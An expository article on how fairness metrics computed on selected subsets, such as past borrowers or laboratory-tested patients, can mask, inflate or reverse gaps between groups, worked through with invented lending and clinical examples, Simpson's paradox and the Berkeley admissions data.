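# Why fairness metrics computed on part of a population can hide or exaggerate group disparities

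## The two metrics and the population they are computed on

A fairness metric compares how a scoring model performs for different groups of people, such as women and men, or black and white loan applicants. Most of these metrics compare the model's decisions with what later happened, so an auditor can compute them only for people whose outcomes are recorded. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its credit model treats two groups alike has repayment records only for the people it lent to. It therefore checks the model on past borrowers, even though the model will be used to score everyone who applies.

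*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a routine problem in lending. Past borrowers are the applicants whom an earlier model rated least risky, so a new model tested on them looks better than it will be on all applicants. The paper focuses on accuracy and profit over all customers together. The effect on a gap between two groups is harder to predict, because the gap is a difference between two rates and testing only on past borrowers can distort each rate by a different amount. The gap among past borrowers may be smaller or larger than the gap among all applicants, or have the opposite sign.

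### Outcomes, scores, groups and subsets

The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if they would default. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. The model gives each applicant a score R, an estimate of the probability that Y = 1. The bank picks a threshold and approves anyone who scores at or above it. The decision D is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

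A is the protected group a person belongs to, defined by race or sex, for example. S = 1 if the person is in the subset of the population whose data the auditor uses to compute the metric, and S = 0 otherwise. The full population is everyone to whom the model's decisions will apply, whatever their value of S. For example, women are a group, while past borrowers are a subset that contains both women and men. Papers use similar words for groups and subsets. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) also uses S = 1 for selection into the data, but its "subgroup" is a protected group. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) uses "subpopulation" for the people among whom it compares the groups, which is much closer to a subset.

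The meaning of Y = 1 also varies by field. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) treats it as the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting, while Kozodoi and colleagues use 1 for default. In medicine, Y = 1 usually means that the patient has the disease, which is a bad outcome, but a positive decision then gives the patient a needed test or treatment. In criminal justice, it usually means reoffending, and a positive classification can harm the person. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook warns that coding default as the positive class swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives. The lending examples below use 1 for repayment and for approval.

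### The definitions, with and without a subset

Equal opportunity is the requirement that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. For any two groups a and b:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of people with Y = 1 whom the model classifies as positive.

Sufficiency runs from the score to the outcome. People with the same score should repay at the same rate, whatever their group:

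P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

Sufficiency is nearly the same as calibration within each group, which also requires the repayment rate that the groups share at each score to equal the score itself, so that 20% of the people scored 0.2 repay. *Classification* proves that any score that satisfies sufficiency can be calibrated by relabelling its values in the same way for every group.

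Auditors often check something coarser, the positive predictive value, which is the share of approved people who repay:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

Positive predictive value combines applicants who only just cleared the threshold with those who cleared it easily. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a well-calibrated score can therefore have different positive predictive values in the two groups, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently. Sufficiency at every score and equal positive predictive values coincide only in special cases, such as when the score takes just two values.

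An audit on past borrowers adds S = 1 to every one of these conditions. The requirements become:

- Equal opportunity in the subset: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a, S = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b, S = 1)
- Sufficiency in the subset: P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b, S = 1), for every r
- Equal positive predictive value in the subset: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b, S = 1)

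D is the audited model's decision. S depends on an earlier decision, which a different model or a loan officer may have made.

For equal opportunity, S = 1 is a second restriction, because the true positive rate already covers only people with Y = 1, those who would repay. Hertweck and Heitz organise their whole account of fairness metrics by such restrictions. The true positive rate compares groups among repayers, and the positive predictive value compares them among approved applicants. Once the auditor adds S = 1, the true positive rate covers only people who would repay *and* got a loan last time. This leaves out the good applicants whom the bank refused, who should matter most in a metric about missed opportunities. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (selective labels are outcomes recorded only after a particular earlier decision), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) also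 write the gap with acceptance as an added condition. They prove that a gap of zero among accepted people does not guarantee a gap of zero in the population.

### Both metrics on one full population

The two metrics can disagree even when they are computed on the whole population. In this invented example, 1,000 people from an advantaged group and 1,000 from a disadvantaged group apply for loans, and we assume the auditor knows whether each applicant would repay.

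| Advantaged group | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 425 | 75 | 500 |
| Would default | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |

| Disadvantaged group | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Would default | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate, calculated from the top row of each table, is 425/500, or 85%, in the advantaged group and 140/200, or 70%, in the disadvantaged group. The positive predictive value, calculated from the first column, is 425/550, or 77%, in the advantaged group and 140/260, or 54%, in the disadvantaged group.

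Each gap is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's rate. The gap in the true positive rate is +15 percentage points, which means the disadvantaged group is served worse, because the bank refuses more of its applicants who would repay. The gap in positive predictive value is also positive, at +23 points, but it makes it look as if the bank favored the disadvantaged group and approved them by a lower standard, because its approved applicants repay less often.

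The sign of the gap also depends on how Y is coded. If the bank coded default as 1 and refusal as the positive decision, the "true positive rate" would be the share of defaulters it refuses. In the same tables, that share is 375/500 = 75% for one group and 680/800 = 85% for the other, a gap of −10 points.

Most of the conflict comes from the base rates, which are 50% and 20%. If p is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate (the share of defaulters whom the bank approves), then

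PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where PPV is the positive predictive value. The false positive rate is 25% in the advantaged group and 15% in the disadvantaged group. Keep the disadvantaged group's own error rates but raise its base rate to 50%, and its positive predictive value comes out at 82%, above the advantaged group's 77%. Alternatively, keep its base rate at 20% and give it the advantaged group's error rates. Its positive predictive value then falls to 46%, so treating the groups identically by outcome would widen this gap to 31 points.

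With the scores in the next table, a single threshold of 0.5 would produce exactly the decisions above, so the bank need not have used two thresholds.

| Score | Advantaged: applicants | Of whom would repay | Disadvantaged: applicants | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 150 | 105 | 30 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 220 | 110 |
| 0.3 | 180 | 54 | 60 | 18 |
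| 0.1 | 150 | 15 | 160 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 120 | 6 | 520 | 26 |

At every score the two groups repay at the same rate, and that rate equals the score, so sufficiency and calibration both hold exactly. The positive predictive values still differ by 23 points because most approved applicants from the disadvantaged group score right at the threshold, while most from the advantaged group score 0.9. Hertweck and Heitz warn that, in general, a difference in repayment rates among approved applicants does not show that the groups faced different thresholds. The 15-point gap in the true positive rate does not show this either.

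With this score, the bank could close the gap in true positive rates by lowering the disadvantaged group's threshold, but this would also lower that group's positive predictive value. At a threshold of 0.1, the group's true positive rate reaches 87%, slightly above the advantaged group's. The bank would then approve 480 people from the disadvantaged group, of whom 174 would repay, so the positive predictive value would drop from 54% to 36%.

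In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a general result: calibration within groups, equal average scores for people with Y = 1, and equal average scores for people with Y = 0 can all hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In the invented population, base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The score is perfectly calibrated, but people who would repay have an average score of 0.72 in the advantaged group and 0.43 in the disadvantaged group.

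The theorem allows equal opportunity and equal positive predictive values to coexist under unequal base rates, provided that the false positive rates differ, because equal opportunity restricts only the people with Y = 1. Chouldechova rearranges the formula above to show how much the false positive rates must differ. To match the advantaged group on both metrics, the model would have to approve 170 of the 200 repayers in the disadvantaged group and only 50 of the 800 defaulters, a false positive rate of about 6%, compared with 25% in the advantaged group. This requires a much more accurate model for the disadvantaged group, which the bank may be unable to build.

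Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased against black defendants because of its error rates. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that black and white defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates. Both used the same data from Broward County, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, if the two groups had equal positive predictive values and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

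Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and found that, at a common cut-off for prime loans, black people who did not default were much less likely to qualify than white people who did not default. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), which used the same kind of score, put the average at 54.0 for white people and 25.6 for black people on a scale from 0 to 100. But the Federal Reserve also found, as quoted in the Daily Herald, that black borrowers "show consistently higher incidences of bad performance than would be predicted" by their scores. Judged by the true positive rate, the cut-off excludes too many black borrowers who would repay, but judged by the outcome rate at a given score, the scores overstate how likely black borrowers are to repay. That overstatement may be modest, since *Classification* plots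 repayment rates by score and describes the groups' curves as reasonably well aligned. Everyone in these data already had a credit score, so they are only a subset of the people who might want a loan.

### Changing the population instead of the metric

So far the metric has changed while the people stayed the same, but an auditor can also keep the metric and change which people it is computed on. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites work by Simson and colleagues in which the same predictions got different fairness scores depending on the exclusions and evaluation subset used.

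The invented bank example can reproduce this. Suppose the bank used to lend to everyone who scored 0.3 or more and is now auditing its plan to raise the threshold to 0.5. Its past borrowers include 479 repayers from the advantaged group and 158 from the disadvantaged group. The new threshold would approve 425 and 140 of them, so the true positive rates are 88.7% and 88.6%. The 15-point gap almost disappears, although the model, threshold and metric are unchanged, because the subset leaves out 4% of the advantaged group's repayers and 21% of the disadvantaged group's, all of whom the new threshold would also refuse.

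The positive predictive values are still 77% and 54% in the audit of past borrowers, because everyone who scores 0.5 or more was already a borrower under the old rule. If the bank looked only at its own records, it would report almost no gap in opportunity and a large gap in repayment. That may be the right result to report, depending on which population the audit should describe, but it is a poor guide to how the new threshold will affect the next 2,000 applicants.

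## How subset gaps add up to a whole-population gap

In the bank's audit of its past borrowers, the groups' true positive rates were almost equal, but among all applicants they were 15 points apart. Splitting each group's repayers into those inside and outside the audited subset shows where the gap comes from.

Every repayer in group a is either in the subset (S = 1) or outside it (S = 0), so the group's approved repayers are the ones approved inside plus the ones approved outside. Dividing by the group's total number of repayers gives

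P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) × P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a, S = 1) + P(S = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) × P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a, S = 0)

or, more briefly,

TPR_a = w_a × TPR_a1 + (1 − w_a) × TPR_a0

Here w_a is the share of the group's repayers who are in the subset, and TPR_a1 and TPR_a0 are the group's true positive rates inside and outside it. A group's true positive rate is therefore a weighted average of its rates in each part of the population. The weights depend only on repayers, so adding applicants who would all default doesn't change them. If the population is split into more than two parts, the sum has one term for each, as long as everyone belongs to exactly one part.

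In the bank example, w is 0.958 for the advantaged group and 0.79 for the disadvantaged group. The second term is zero for both, so the overall rates are 0.958 × 0.887 = 0.85 and 0.79 × 0.886 = 0.70. An audit of past borrowers leaves out w, so it compares only 0.887 with 0.886.

### Splitting the gap

Suppose a second bank divides its applicants into people with long credit histories, who are easy to score, and people with short ones, who are hard to score. Each group contains 100 people who would repay.

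| Repayers approved | Long history | Short history | All repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Disadvantaged group | 19 of 20 (95%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| Gap | −5 points | −5 points | +19 points |

The disadvantaged group does 5 points better both among people with long histories and among those with short histories, but 19 points worse overall. This happens because most of its repayers have short histories, and the model misses many short-history repayers in both groups.

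To see how much of the gap comes from this difference in mix, give the advantaged group the disadvantaged group's mix of histories. Its true positive rate would be 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 58%, which is 5 points below the disadvantaged group's 63%. Giving it back its own mix raises the rate from 58% to 82%, or 24 points. The overall gap is the sum of these steps, −5 + 24 = 19. With a for the advantaged group and b for the disadvantaged group, the general formula is

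TPR_a − TPR_b = [w_b × (TPR_a1 − TPR_b1) + (1 − w_b) × (TPR_a0 − TPR_b0)] + (w_a − w_b) × (TPR_a1 − TPR_a0)

The square brackets contain the within-subset part, an average of the subset gaps. The last term, the composition part, is a product, so it is zero if the groups have the same mix or if the model finds repayers equally often in both subsets. When the mixes are the same, the overall gap must lie between the subset gaps, so no reversal is possible.

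A smaller difference in mix than 80/20 against 20/80 can also cancel the disadvantaged group's lead. The model's true positive rates differ by 40 points between long and short histories, so a 12.5-point difference in the share of repayers with long histories produces a composition part of 5 points, which is enough to cancel the lead. If 67.5% of the disadvantaged group's repayers had long histories, against 80% in the advantaged group, both groups would have a true positive rate of 82%.

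The formula averages the subset gaps using the disadvantaged group's weights, but the advantaged group's weights would be equally valid if the last term were adjusted to match. The choice makes no difference in the table because the gap is −5 points in both subsets. If the model instead approved only 36 of the disadvantaged group's 80 short-history repayers (45%), the gap would be −5 points among repayers with long histories and +5 among those with short ones, and the overall gap would be 27 points.

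| Weights used for the subset gaps | Within-subset part | Composition part | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group's (80/20) | −3 | +30 | +27 |
| Disadvantaged group's (20/80) | +3 | +24 | +27 |
| Average of the two (50/50) | 0 | +27 | +27 |

So an auditor could use the same counts to report that the model slightly favours or slightly disfavours the disadvantaged group after accounting for credit history, depending on which group's weights they use as the reference. Anyone who publishes such a split should state the reference weights and preferably also show the result with the other group's weights.

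For the first bank, the within-subset part is 0.1 points and the composition part is 14.9. The bank's own earlier lending rule defines the subset, so the composition part measures how many more of the disadvantaged group's good applicants that rule shut out. It reflects the bank's decisions, not just the makeup of the applicant pool.

### The same arithmetic for positive predictive value

Positive predictive value has a matching identity:

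PPV_a = v_a × PPV_a1 + (1 − v_a) × PPV_a0

The weight v_a = P(S = 1 | D = 1, A = a) is the share of group a's approved applicants who are in the subset. The gap splits in the same way, with v in place of w.

Suppose the second bank also approves some people who would default. In the advantaged group, 8 of them have long histories and 10 have short ones. In the disadvantaged group, 1 has a long history and 36 have short ones. The advantaged group then has 80 approved applicants with long histories, of whom 90% repay, and 20 with short histories, of whom 50% repay. The disadvantaged group has 20 with long histories, of whom 95% repay, and 80 with short histories, of whom 55% repay. These percentages match the earlier table because, in this invented example, the number of approvals equals the number of repayers in every cell. The positive predictive value is 82% for the advantaged group and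 63% for the disadvantaged group, so the gap is again −5 points in each subset and +19 overall.

The gaps in positive predictive value and true positive rate can move in opposite directions when the bank changes its decisions. Suppose it turns away 60 of the 80 short-history applicants it had approved from the disadvantaged group, without regard to who would repay, losing 33 repayers and 27 defaulters. Of the 20 who remain, 11 repay, which is still 55%. But long-history applicants now make up half of the group's approvals, so its overall positive predictive value rises from 63% to 75% (30 of 40), and the gap narrows from 19 points to 7. The group's true positive rate falls from 63% to 30%, and that gap widens from 19 points to 52. The bank therefore looks fairer by positive predictive value, even though its only change was to refuse more people from the disadvantaged group.

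This happens because the bank's decisions set the weights for positive predictive value. The weights for the true positive rate depend only on who would repay and which subset they belong to, so they stay the same when the threshold moves. But the weights for positive predictive value are much easier to obtain, because a bank can run its new model on every applicant and count the approvals inside and outside the subset without knowing any outcomes. To get the weights for the true positive rate, it would need to know how many of the people it once refused would have repaid.

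Sufficiency follows the same pattern at each score, with weights equal to each subset's share of the group's members who have that score. Suppose that, among applicants scored 0.5, those with long histories repay 60% of the time and those with short histories 40%, whatever their group. Sufficiency then holds at this score in each subset. But if 80% of the advantaged group's applicants at 0.5 have long histories and only 20% of the disadvantaged group's do, the groups' repayment rates at that score are 56% and 44%, and sufficiency fails by 12 points in the full population. If the score were calibrated in each subset, applicants scored 0.5 would repay half the time whatever their history, so differences in the groups' mix of histories couldn't produce a gap. Calibration in every subset of every group therefore carries over to the full population, but sufficiency in every subset may not.

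### Simpson's paradox and the Berkeley admissions

Statisticians call this kind of reversal, seen at the second bank, Simpson's paradox or the Yule–Simpson paradox, after papers by Yule in 1903 and Simpson in 1951. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, describe the textbook medical version, in which a new treatment has a higher cure rate than the standard one for every patient type, but reports from clinics and hospitals show a higher overall cure rate for the standard treatment. They trace the paradox to implicitly using two aggregation rules that are incoherent together. In the bank example, these rules are the 80/20 weights for one group and the 20/80 weights for the other.

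The best-known real case is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) reports that Berkeley accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, a gap of 9 points that suggested discrimination against women. But in most of the selected departments the paper examines, the acceptance rate was higher for women. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. When Buyl and De Bie weight each department by its total number of applicants, men and women together, women have the higher average acceptance rate. Using the same weights for both sexes removes the composition part of the gap, just as giving the two groups the same mix of credit histories did.

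Buyl and De Bie, following Wachter and colleagues, argue that neither way of aggregating is better in itself, but that the choice can change the conclusion. This is more cautious than the common telling, which treats the department figures as the truth and the overall figure as a mistake. The department figures are better evidence of whether admissions committees preferred men, since each committee could choose only among its own applicants. For whether women had the same chance of getting into Berkeley, the relevant figures are the overall admission rates, 35% for women and 44% for men. A university can produce that gap even with fair committees if it gives few places to the departments women apply to.

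The choice is no clearer for the second bank. Its overall gap of 19 points does not mean that the model treats people from the disadvantaged group worse than similar people from the advantaged group, and a bank that assumed so might look for the wrong remedy. It would help more to improve the model until it recognises short-history repayers as reliably as long-history ones, at 90% in the advantaged group and 95% in the disadvantaged group, which would bring the overall gap to −5 points. But the subset gaps can mislead too. If people in the disadvantaged group have short credit histories because lenders refused them in the past, comparing only people with similar histories leaves out the effect of those refusals.

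The gap within subsets depends on how the population is divided. If the second bank's 200 repayers are divided by birth month instead, and birth month has nothing to do with credit history or approval, every month will show a gap of about +19 points. Finer divisions don't resolve this, because the subsets soon become too small to give reliable gaps. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a method for auditing clinical risk models, notes that the effective sample size for a gap in true positive rates is the number of positive cases in the smaller cell, however many people the cell contains. The second bank's disadvantaged group has only 20 long-history repayers, so if the model had missed one more of them, the group's 5-point lead in that subset would have disappeared.

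Averages can also hide gaps without reversing them, so the overall gap can be zero even when every subset has a large one. In a toy example by Buyl and De Bie, men and women receive positive decisions at the same 50% rate. But lighter-skinned women receive them more often than lighter-skinned men, and the reverse is true among darker-skinned people. These two gaps cancel out in the overall rates.

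### Metrics that are not averages of subset values

*Average Collapsibility of Some Association Measures* (2011) calls a measure of association collapsible over a third variable if no reversal occurs and the measure has the same value within each level of that variable as it has overall. A statistician can then drop the variable, which is why Vellaisamy (2014), in *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility*, treats collapsibility as a matter of reducing dimensions. The gap in true positive rates is not collapsible in this sense at either bank. But the overall true positive rate is a weighted average of its subset values, a weaker property that is still useful to an auditor and that many common metrics lack.

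| Metric | Average of subset values? | Weights, or what the auditor needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Yes | People with Y = 1 |
| False positive rate | Yes | People with Y = 0 |
| Positive predictive value | Yes | People with D = 1 |
| Accuracy (share of decisions that are correct) | Yes | Everyone |
| Brier score (mean squared difference between score and outcome) | Yes | Everyone |
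| F1 (combines true positive rate and positive predictive value) | Yes | Number with Y = 1 plus number with D = 1 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate) | No | Both rates in each subset, with their own weights |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | No | All four counts of right and wrong decisions in each subset |
| Expected calibration error | No | Size and direction of the error in each score band |
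| Area under the ROC curve | No | Individual scores and outcomes |

The metrics marked "yes" are means or ratios of one count to another, and each subset's weight is its share of the denominator. Overall balanced accuracy need not be a weighted average of the subset values, because the two rates it averages have different denominators. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of positives and 50% of negatives in one subset, and 50% of positives and 90% of negatives in another. Its balanced accuracy is 70% in each. If nine-tenths of the positives are in the first subset and nine-tenths of the negatives are in the second, both overall rates are 86%, so overall balanced accuracy is also 86%.

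Whether an auditor can average a metric across subsets is separate from whether the metric is sensitive to the base rate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) held the true positive and false positive rates fixed and varied the share of people with Y = 1. Accuracy, positive predictive value and F1 changed, while balanced accuracy did not. Yet balanced accuracy is the only one of these four metrics that an auditor cannot average across subsets.

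Expected calibration error is the average, across score bands, of the absolute difference between the mean score and the outcome rate. Opposite errors can cancel when subsets are pooled. If people with a score of 0.5 repay at 60% in one subset and at 40% in another of equal size, the error is 10 points in each subset and zero overall.

The most widely used metric in the "no" rows is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC is an average over pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. When a population is divided in two, many of these pairs have one member in each subset, so neither subset's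 AUC includes them.

At the first bank, which used to lend to everyone who scored 0.3 or more, the 200 repayers and 800 defaulters in the disadvantaged group form 160,000 pairs:

| Repayer | Defaulter | Pairs | Repayer ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past borrower | Past borrower | 25,596 | 62% |
| Refused earlier | Refused earlier | 26,796 | 58% |
| Past borrower | Refused earlier | 100,804 | 100% |
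| Refused earlier | Past borrower | 6,804 | 0% |
| All repayers | All defaulters | 160,000 | 83% |

The AUC is 0.62 among past borrowers, 0.58 among people refused earlier and 0.83 for the whole group. The whole-group AUC is not a weighted average of the other two because it also compares past borrowers with people refused earlier. Two-thirds of the pairs of a repayer and a defaulter have one person on each side of the old lending threshold, and in most of those the repayer is above it.

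Among all applicants, the advantaged group's AUC is 0.87, which differs from the disadvantaged group's by about 5 points. Among past borrowers it is 0.79, and the gap is 18 points. Restricting the data to past borrowers almost closed the gap in true positive rates, but it more than triples the gap in AUC. The AUC gap grows because 220 of the disadvantaged group's 320 past borrowers have a score of exactly 0.5, so the model can't rank them against each other, while the scores of the advantaged group's past borrowers are more spread out.

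A similar effect appears in spatial statistics. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) constructs a map on which a point's east–west position predicts where points are dense, with an AUC of about 0.7. The map has a dense subregion and a sparse one, and the AUC within each is close to 0.5 because position distinguishes the two subregions but doesn't predict density inside either. In another of the paper's examples, distance to the nearest fault is the predictor, and the AUC drops from 0.89 to 0.79 when the analysis keeps only places within 20 km of a fault. According to the paper, AUC typically falls when the retained area is more homogeneous. Past borrowers are also more homogeneous than applicants.

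The missing pairs matter for protected groups as well as for subsets. Wang, Hong and colleagues point out in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* that some fairness metrics based on ranking ignore comparisons across groups. A lending model could rank people perfectly within each gender, giving both women and men an AUC of 1, and still place most women who would repay below men who would default.

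This is a practical difficulty in medicine, where AUC is a standard measure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and includes AUC among the few it describes as essential, along with a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit. Net benefit credits true positives and subtracts a penalty for false positives, per patient. If several hospitals publish both figures for the same model and use the same threshold, a reader can average the net benefits, weighted by number of patients. Calculating the combined AUC requires pooling the patients' individual scores and outcomes.

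## Which kinds of selection change which metric

Auditing only past borrowers nearly erased the first bank's gap in true positive rates but left its gap in positive predictive value unchanged. Other ways of choosing the subset change the second gap but not the first. To predict which metric will change, an auditor needs to know whether selection depends on the score, the outcome, the group or something else that predicts the outcome.

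### When the subset gives the right answer

Bayes' rule links a group's true positive rate in the subset to its rate in the full population:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a, S = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) × P(S = 1 | D = 1, Y = 1, A = a) / P(S = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

The final fraction compares how often approved repayers enter the subset with how often all repayers do. If selection is independent of the decision among people in the same group with Y = 1, the fraction is 1 and the two rates are equal.

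For sufficiency, the same step gives

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, R = r, A = a) / P(S = 1 | R = r, A = a)

This fraction is 1 if selection is independent of the outcome among people in the same group with the same score. Replacing R = r with D = 1 gives the matching condition for positive predictive value, that selection is independent of the outcome among a group's approved members.

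Selection on the outcome does not distort the true positive rate, because that rate covers only people with Y = 1. Selection on the score does not distort sufficiency, because sufficiency compares people with the same score. Selection on the group alone distorts neither. If an audit includes ten times as many men as women, the rates for women are noisier but not biased.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved a general version of these conditions. Given a causal graph that includes selection, an analyst can recover the distribution of y given x from selected data alone if and only if selection is independent of y given x. This is the condition for sufficiency when y is the outcome and x is the score and group, and the condition for the true positive rate when y is the decision and x is the outcome and group. Where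 the condition fails, the auditor needs outside data or further assumptions, because more records of the same kind don't help. An auditor can rarely use the records to check whether the condition holds, since that takes outcomes for people outside the subset, and mostly has to argue from knowledge of how people got into the data.

### Selection on the score

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of a disease and refers anyone who scores 0.3 or more to a specialist. Y = 1 means that the patient has the disease, and D = 1 means a referral. The hospital runs a confirmatory laboratory test only on patients who score at least 0.1, so the audit covers only them. Each group contains 100 patients with the disease:

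| Patients with the disease | Score 0.3 or more | Score from 0.1 to 0.3 | Score below 0.1 | True positive rate, all patients | True positive rate, tested patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 60 of 90 (67%) |
| Disadvantaged group | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40% | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The gap is 20 points among all patients but zero among tested patients. Leaving out people who score below the threshold can only raise a group's true positive rate, because everyone this removes from the calculation is a missed case. The rate rises most for the group with the most missed cases at very low scores, which here is the disadvantaged group. The gap can also change sign. If ten of that group's patients had scored below 0.1 instead of between 0.1 and 0.3, its true positive rate among tested patients would be 40 of 50, or 80%, and the measured gap would be −13 points.

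The calibration curve, which plots the observed disease rate at each score, doesn't change at the scores where the hospital tests patients. The hospital tests everyone who scores 0.2, so the disease rate at 0.2 is the same in the subset as in the full population. Apart from noise, it would also be the same if the hospital tested all of the advantaged group's patients at that score and a random half of the disadvantaged group's. But the curve loses its lower end, so the audit couldn't detect whether the model badly understated risk for the disadvantaged group's patients below 0.1, where 40 of the group's 100 cases are.

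Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes a hypothetical cancer screening programme in which 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only 40 of 400 with normal scans do. The scan finds 91% of the cancers among biopsied patients. If patients without a biopsy had cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result, the scan would find 57% of the cancers among all patients.

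Whether selection changes positive predictive value depends on which scores are selected. Testing only patients who score at least 0.1 doesn't change it, because every referred patient is still in the data. But suppose the score is calibrated, all referred patients score either 0.4 or 0.8, and specialists treat those who score 0.8 immediately, without the laboratory test. The referred patients who are tested then all score 0.4, so the measured positive predictive value is 0.4, which is lower than the value for all referred patients.

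| Referred patients | Score 0.8 | Score 0.4 | Positive predictive value, all referred | Positive predictive value, tested only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 60, of whom 48 have the disease | 30, of whom 12 have it | 60 of 90 (67%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Disadvantaged group | 20, of whom 16 have the disease | 60, of whom 24 have it | 40 of 80 (50%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

A 17-point gap in positive predictive value disappears even though the disease rate at each score is unchanged. Positive predictive value is the average of the calibration curve over the people above the threshold, and removing the people with the highest scores changes that average more for the group that had more of them. The same missing tests reverse the gap in true positive rates. Among tested patients, the model finds 12 of 42 cases (29%) in the advantaged group and 24 of 44 (55%) in the disadvantaged group.

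All this assumes that selection depends on the audited score and nothing else that predicts the disease, but doctors also consider symptoms that the model ignores. Suppose 100 patients in the disadvantaged group score 0.2, and 20 of them have the disease. If doctors test all 20 because of their symptoms, along with 30 of the other 80, the observed disease rate at that score is 40% instead of 20%. The calibration curve shifts because, among patients with the same score, those with the disease are more likely to be tested.

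### Selection on the outcome and the group

A disease registry might keep every confirmed case but lose contact with patients without the disease, more often in one group than in the other. Suppose it has complete records for the advantaged group but is missing a random half of the disadvantaged group's patients without the disease.

Among 100 patients from the disadvantaged group with a well-calibrated score of 0.2, 20 have the disease and 80 do not. The registry includes all 20 patients with the disease but only 40 of the 80 without it, so the observed disease rate is 20 of 60, or 33%. In the advantaged group, the observed rate is still 20%. The model therefore appears to understate the disadvantaged group's risk, and a hospital that raised that group's scores to compensate would make accurate scores too high.

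The size of the distortion follows from the odds. If the registry keeps people with the disease k times as often as people without it, the odds of disease at every score are k times too high, so a calibrated score r goes with an observed rate of

k × r / (k × r + 1 − r)

Here k is 2. A score of 0.4 goes with an observed rate of 57% and a score of 0.8 with 89%.

The true positive rate doesn't change, because the registry has every patient with the disease. Positive predictive value does change. The disadvantaged group had 40 referred patients with the disease and 40 without. With half of those without the disease missing from the registry, the group's positive predictive value rises from 50% to 67%, the same as the advantaged group's. An auditor would therefore miss a real gap in positive predictive value, and would wrongly conclude from the calibration curve that sufficiency fails.

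Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result. If each group's base rate changes but the distribution of features stays the same among people with the same group and outcome, each group's true positive rate, false positive rate and AUC stay fixed, while positive predictive values can diverge between groups. Their example is a hospital model from 2019 that is still in use in 2023, after a disease has become more common in one group. Randomly losing healthy patients has the same effect on the data. They call this robustness a reason to prefer metrics based on error rates when base rates may shift. However, the assumption is strong. If the registry lost track of patients whose disease the model had missed, rather than a random set of healthy patients, the true positive rate would be too high.

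Developers of clinical models sometimes create this kind of selection on purpose. When a disease is rare, they may discard some healthy patients from the training data or duplicate sick ones. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reports earlier research in which models trained this way systematically overestimated risk, with no improvement in discrimination. Standard recalibration did not fully fix the models. A model trained on such data actually overstates risk, whereas a good model evaluated on the registry only appeared to understate it.

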